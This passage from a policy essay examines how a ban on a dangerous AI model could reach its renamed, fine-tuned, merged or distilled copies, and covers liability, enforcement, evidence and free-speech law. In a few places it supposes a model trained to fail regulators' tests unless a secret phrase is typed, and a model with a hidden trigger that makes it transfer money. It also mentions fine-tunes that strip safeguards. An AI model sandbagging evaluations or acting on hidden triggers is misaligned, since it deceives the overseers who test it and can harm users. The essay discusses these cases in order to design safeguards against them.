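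| A business with the model inside its product | To replace it | Six months after the order |
| A private user | None | |

The six-month period is based on DoorDash's estimate of how long it might take to replace a model embedded in a larger system. That delay would be tolerable if the original model was banned because it can build cyberattacks, since a delivery company's customer-service assistant is unlikely to be used for that. If the original had a hidden trigger that made it transfer money, six months would be far too long, and the regulator would need a power to shorten the period.

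The rule would leave out private users, even though the person most likely to misuse a dangerous model may be someone alone with a laptop. Using a model to attack a network is already a crime, and enforcing a ban on possession would mean searching people's computers. The Palestine Action ban led to thousands of arrests, and a ban on possessing a popular file could affect many more people who meant no harm. Anyone who passed the file on would still count as a supplier.

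Deciding how much a person must know before the law punishes them is harder. Liability for honest mistakes, as under the US Commerce Department's suspended rule on subsidiaries, makes companies careful, but a small firm can't compare the weights of every model it downloads with those of banned models. Requiring actual knowledge protects that firm, but it also protects a company that deliberately avoids checking.

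The rule should probably set different standards for prison and for fines. To imprison someone, a prosecutor should have to prove that the person knew which model they had started from, but not that they knew about the ban, much as in US drug analogue law. A company could be fined for not making reasonable enquiries, such as asking its supplier in writing what a model was built from. If the supplier lied, it would be liable instead of the company. A programmer who used a disguised model through an ordinary subscription would not be at risk.

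### Where published weights can still be controlled

The most serious flaw in the analogy is that nobody can recall published weights. The police can disrupt the meetings, money and followers that a banned group needs, but a model file only has to be stored somewhere.

In a *Lawfare* article of September 2026, Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a developer has published a model's weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says a US ban could take effect at platforms such as Hugging Face, where people download weights, and at cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many rent computers to run them. MacCarthy thinks banning open models in general would be a terrible idea, but wants a ban on dangerous ones that have failed a mandatory safety assessment.

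The usual objection, which MacCarthy quotes from the reporter Tony Peng, is that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a US ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded them anyway. MacCarthy replies that people say the same about gun control, and that governments enforce laws on copyright and child abuse images even though some people break them. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want to go.

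That reply works for companies, but MacCarthy's claim that bad actors would have to use one of these platforms or cloud services is too strong. People can send files directly to each other, and anyone who downloaded the model before the ban already has it. The largest open-weight models need equipment few individuals own, so losing access to cloud hosting would be a real obstacle even for someone with a copy. But a small or heavily compressed model can run on a laptop, with no company involved that a regulator could order to stop.

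A ban that mainly removes legitimate users may also weaken defenders. A letter on open weights published by Microsoft (2026) makes this argument, saying that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Microsoft has a commercial interest, as one of the cloud companies a ban would affect, but the point is fair. Clause 7 partly addresses it, because the regulator could let approved hosts run the banned model for security teams, much as the US government let approved organisations use Mythos 5. The letter also says that modified versions are hard to trace. A regulator that has a model's file can usually establish which model it came from, so finding the copies is likely to be harder.

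MacCarthy considers foreign companies and data centres the real enforcement problem, and proposes cooperation with China on narrow, technical risks. He suggests gaining leverage by making compliance with safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States. That condition would not affect a host in Singapore with no American customers, so the draft could do little about such a host unless Singapore had a similar rule.

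Models are most surely controlled before they are published. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of openness, in which how widely a developer may release a model depends on a risk assessment. An alias rule would come too late to control an original model that was already public, but it could still stop a company from publishing an altered version that it had kept private.

### Eight cases

Suppose a government has banned GLM-5.3, Zhipu's open-weight model, because it can build working cyberattacks. The table shows which of eight other models the ban would cover. All but the last have new names. The name test covers only models whose names are on the register. The lineage test covers models whose weights came from GLM-5.3, and the capability test covers models that can build attacks about as well as GLM-5.3 can.

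| Model | Name test | Lineage test | Capability test | Draft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed copy | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rebranded API | No | Yes | Yes, unless filters block the ability | Yes, unless the host has permission |
| Compressed copy | No | Yes | Almost always | Yes, unless the supplier shows that the ability has gone |
| Light fine-tune | No | Yes | Usually | Yes, with the same exception |
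| Heavy fine-tune | No | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, with the same exception |
| Merge of GLM-5.3 and a lawful model | No | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, with the same exception |
| Distilled model | No | No | Possibly | No, unless the government bans it separately |
| Unrelated model called GLM-5.3 | Yes | No | Probably not | No |

The name test agrees with the draft only on the distilled model, and only because that model happens to have a new name.

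A capability test comes closest to measuring what worries the government. An article in Just Security opposes export controls on open models and recommends judging the risk of each model instead. To avoid testing every copy, the draft rule presumes that a derivative is dangerous and uses capability tests only when a supplier disputes this.

The rebranded API is a hard case when the seller adds filters. Suppose a company sells a homework helper that runs GLM-5.3 on the company's own servers and blocks every question about hacking. A safer rule would not count the filters as a material difference, even though customers can't remove them and the product is arguably harmless. Filters fail, as Amazon's researchers showed when they got around Fable's, and the company still holds a complete copy of the banned weights. The company would have to apply for permission under clause 7, and the regulator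 could then check the filters and the security of the servers. A company that published the weights could not use this route, because anyone who downloaded them could run the model without the filters.

Some light fine-tunes exist only to remove a model's safeguards. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director of the nonprofit CivAI, asked a Chinese open-weight model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. Under the draft, the ban covers a stripped version of GLM-5.3 from the start. Officials assessing an original open-weight model should also test it without its safeguards, because attackers would not use the version that has them.

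Under the draft, no set amount of further training automatically frees a heavily fine-tuned model, because the amount of training is a poor guide to what a model can still do. Developers would like a fixed threshold because they could calculate in advance whether they had passed it. The drawback of having none is that a model ten steps removed from GLM-5.3, built by people who had never heard of it, could still need clearance.

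The cost would be lower if developers who built on a cleared model didn't have to apply again. But someone could suppress the ability just enough to get clearance, then restore it in the next version. A seller might also train the model to fail the regulator's tests unless the user typed a secret phrase. The regulator could guard against both tricks by letting its testers fine-tune the model to try to bring the ability back. The House committees put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at about $4,400. If skilled testers spent many times that sum and still couldn't restore the ability, the regulator could reasonably clear the model and everything built from it. If they did restore it, the regulator should refuse clearance.

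For a merge, the draft counts any contribution from GLM-5.3 and relies on the right to show a difference. The main alternative, exempting a model that took less than, say, 5% of its weights from GLM-5.3, would spare hobbyists who blend many models. But people would design merges to stay just below the limit, as they could under a 50% rule. Someone who used a parent model without knowing that it came from GLM-5.3 would commit no crime, but they would have to withdraw the merge once an order named it.

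Excluding distilled models is the draft's largest gap, because a model trained on another model's answers can learn much of what that model can do. A company could use GLM-5.3 to train a replacement and sell that instead. But published text increasingly includes answers from many models, so a developer may not know which models' answers it has used. A broad definition could therefore cover a large part of the industry, and tests based on models' answers could not reliably distinguish deliberate distillation from accidental use of published answers.

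The gap would be smaller if the law also forbade running a banned model to produce training data. The company would then break the law by using the teacher, whether or not the student was banned. If the student could build attacks, the government would have to test it and ban it under its own name, as with any other dangerous model.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under the Terrorism Act, the same minister bans a group and decides what counts as another name for it. There are good arguments for keeping both decisions with a minister, who answers to Parliament, can see secret intelligence about who is behind a product, and can act in a day. But a minister may also decide on an alias for reasons unrelated to identity, as British ministers did when they revoked the one on Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham largely for diplomatic reasons.

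Political and technical decisions are easier to separate for AI models than for terrorist organisations. A minister should decide whether a model is too dangerous to allow, and Parliament should vote on that decision, because it is a political judgment. An expert body should decide the technical question of whether one model came from another. Anyone affected could appeal to a tribunal, which should be able to order a new comparison of the weights instead of only reviewing whether the regulator acted reasonably.

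When the regulator has both sets of weights, the standard of proof matters less, because the main risk is human error rather than a chance match. Two laboratories should therefore obtain the files separately and repeat the test before every order. With that safeguard, the ordinary civil standard (more likely than not) would be enough to remove a product from sale.

For a hosted service, the regulator may at first have only the model's answers as evidence. That is too weak for an order but should be enough to justify demanding the company's weights and supplier records. A company that refused could face a fine. The regulator should not presume that the model is the banned one just because a company fails to produce records, since a small reseller may have lost them or never had any.

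In a criminal trial, the prosecutor should have to prove descent beyond reasonable doubt when there is no order. The burden of showing a material difference should also be lighter for defendants than for companies that want to sell a product. Defendants would only need to produce some real evidence that the danger had gone, such as test results, and the prosecutor would then have to prove that it had not.

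### A public register and an end date

A public register gives people fair warning, which the Commerce Department's confidential letter to Anthropic did not. But malicious people can also use it to learn which models are worth looking for, a problem that a list of terrorist groups shares only partly. This does little harm if the model is already well known for the ability in question. And if thousands of people have copied a file, they can't obey a ban that is kept secret from them.

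The register should list the model's names, the hashes of known copies and a general reason for the ban. Publishing the hashes would give evaders little help. The register should leave out the prompts that testers used to elicit the dangerous behaviour. An affected supplier would still need enough detail to contest the decision, so the regulator might have to share the test results in confidence.

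The case for an end date rests partly on how quickly other models catch up. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. If several lawful models can soon do what GLM-5.3 does, the ban on its descendants burdens their makers without protecting anyone. The government would then have to ban those other models too or lift the ban.

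Automatic expiry could also lift the ban on a dangerous model because an official missed a deadline, and a patient seller could wait for the ban to end. Two years seems a reasonable compromise. The American five-year review of terrorist listings would be much too slow for models, while annual renewal might take up the time of the people who should be testing new ones. The ban on the original model should expire on the same schedule, because it makes little sense to renew an alias without checking the original. To renew a ban, the regulator should have to repeat the original test and compare the result with those of lawfully available models.

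### Is a model a form of speech?

A government that bans published weights stops people from sharing a file, and some lawyers in the United States regard this as censorship. In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that language models are data representing a collection of human speech, and that their developers choose what goes into the collection and how much weight to give it, much as an editor chooses articles. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that curating other people's speech is itself expression, even when algorithms do the work. Paradis concludes that courts should apply strict scrutiny, under which a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

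Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reaches the opposite conclusion, starting from a 1990s case. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required permission from the State Department, which refused. A federal appeals court held that his source code was protected speech because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. (The court later withdrew that opinion, and the two sides settled.) Rozenshtein points out that nobody communicates ideas by reading billions of weights, which serve mainly to make a computer do something. A padlock isn't speech, even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works.

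Paradis answers that nobody can read the marks on a CD either, yet the law protects the music. This is a good reply to the point about readability, but a CD plays the songs its makers recorded, while a model can produce text that neither its developer nor its user had thought of. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, which Rozenshtein wrote with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, relies on this difference. They argue that a government may restrict weights because of what they do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. They compare this to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it also stops protesters from burning effigies.

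Their reply is fairly convincing for a ban on GLM-5.3 as a tool for cyberattacks. It would not justify a ban on DeepSeek's R1 for repeating the Chinese government's views on Taiwan, because that ban would target what the model says. The three lawyers themselves agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. An alias rule would make a ban on R1 worse by extending it to models whose makers had never chosen those views on Taiwan. A government worried about political bias would be safer requiring disclosure or limiting what its own departments buy.

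Another objection is that the public has a constitutional right to receive what models produce. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* summarises a 2026 paper by the organisation's lawyer Corbin Barthold that makes this argument. Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights could violate users' rights if they stopped people from using a model, but notes that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That point is weaker here, because the draft also forbids hosting a banned model. The better answer is that users can get nearly all the same information from other models.

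The courts have not settled the matter. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models after a series of Supreme Court rulings. American regulators have sometimes avoided the problem. For example, an export rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations but exempted open-weight models (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*). An alias rule with the same exemption would be easier to defend in court but nearly useless, because most of the copies it is meant to cover come from published weights.

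*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. The draft alias rule is not formally a licensing system, but it would feel like one to a developer who had to prove that a derivative was safe before publishing it. The right to show a material difference helps because it keeps the ban from covering harmless models. That right would help little if the regulator could take a year to answer, so the law should set a deadline of perhaps 60 days, after which the developer could ask a court to decide.

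A British court would probably spend less time on whether weights are speech. It would be more likely to ask whether the ban was a proportionate limit on freedom of expression, as the judges did in the Palestine Action case, and whether a less intrusive measure would have worked. For an open-weight model, the government would have to explain why restricting hosting, without banning the file itself, was not enough. Its answer would be strongest for a small model that anyone can run at home.
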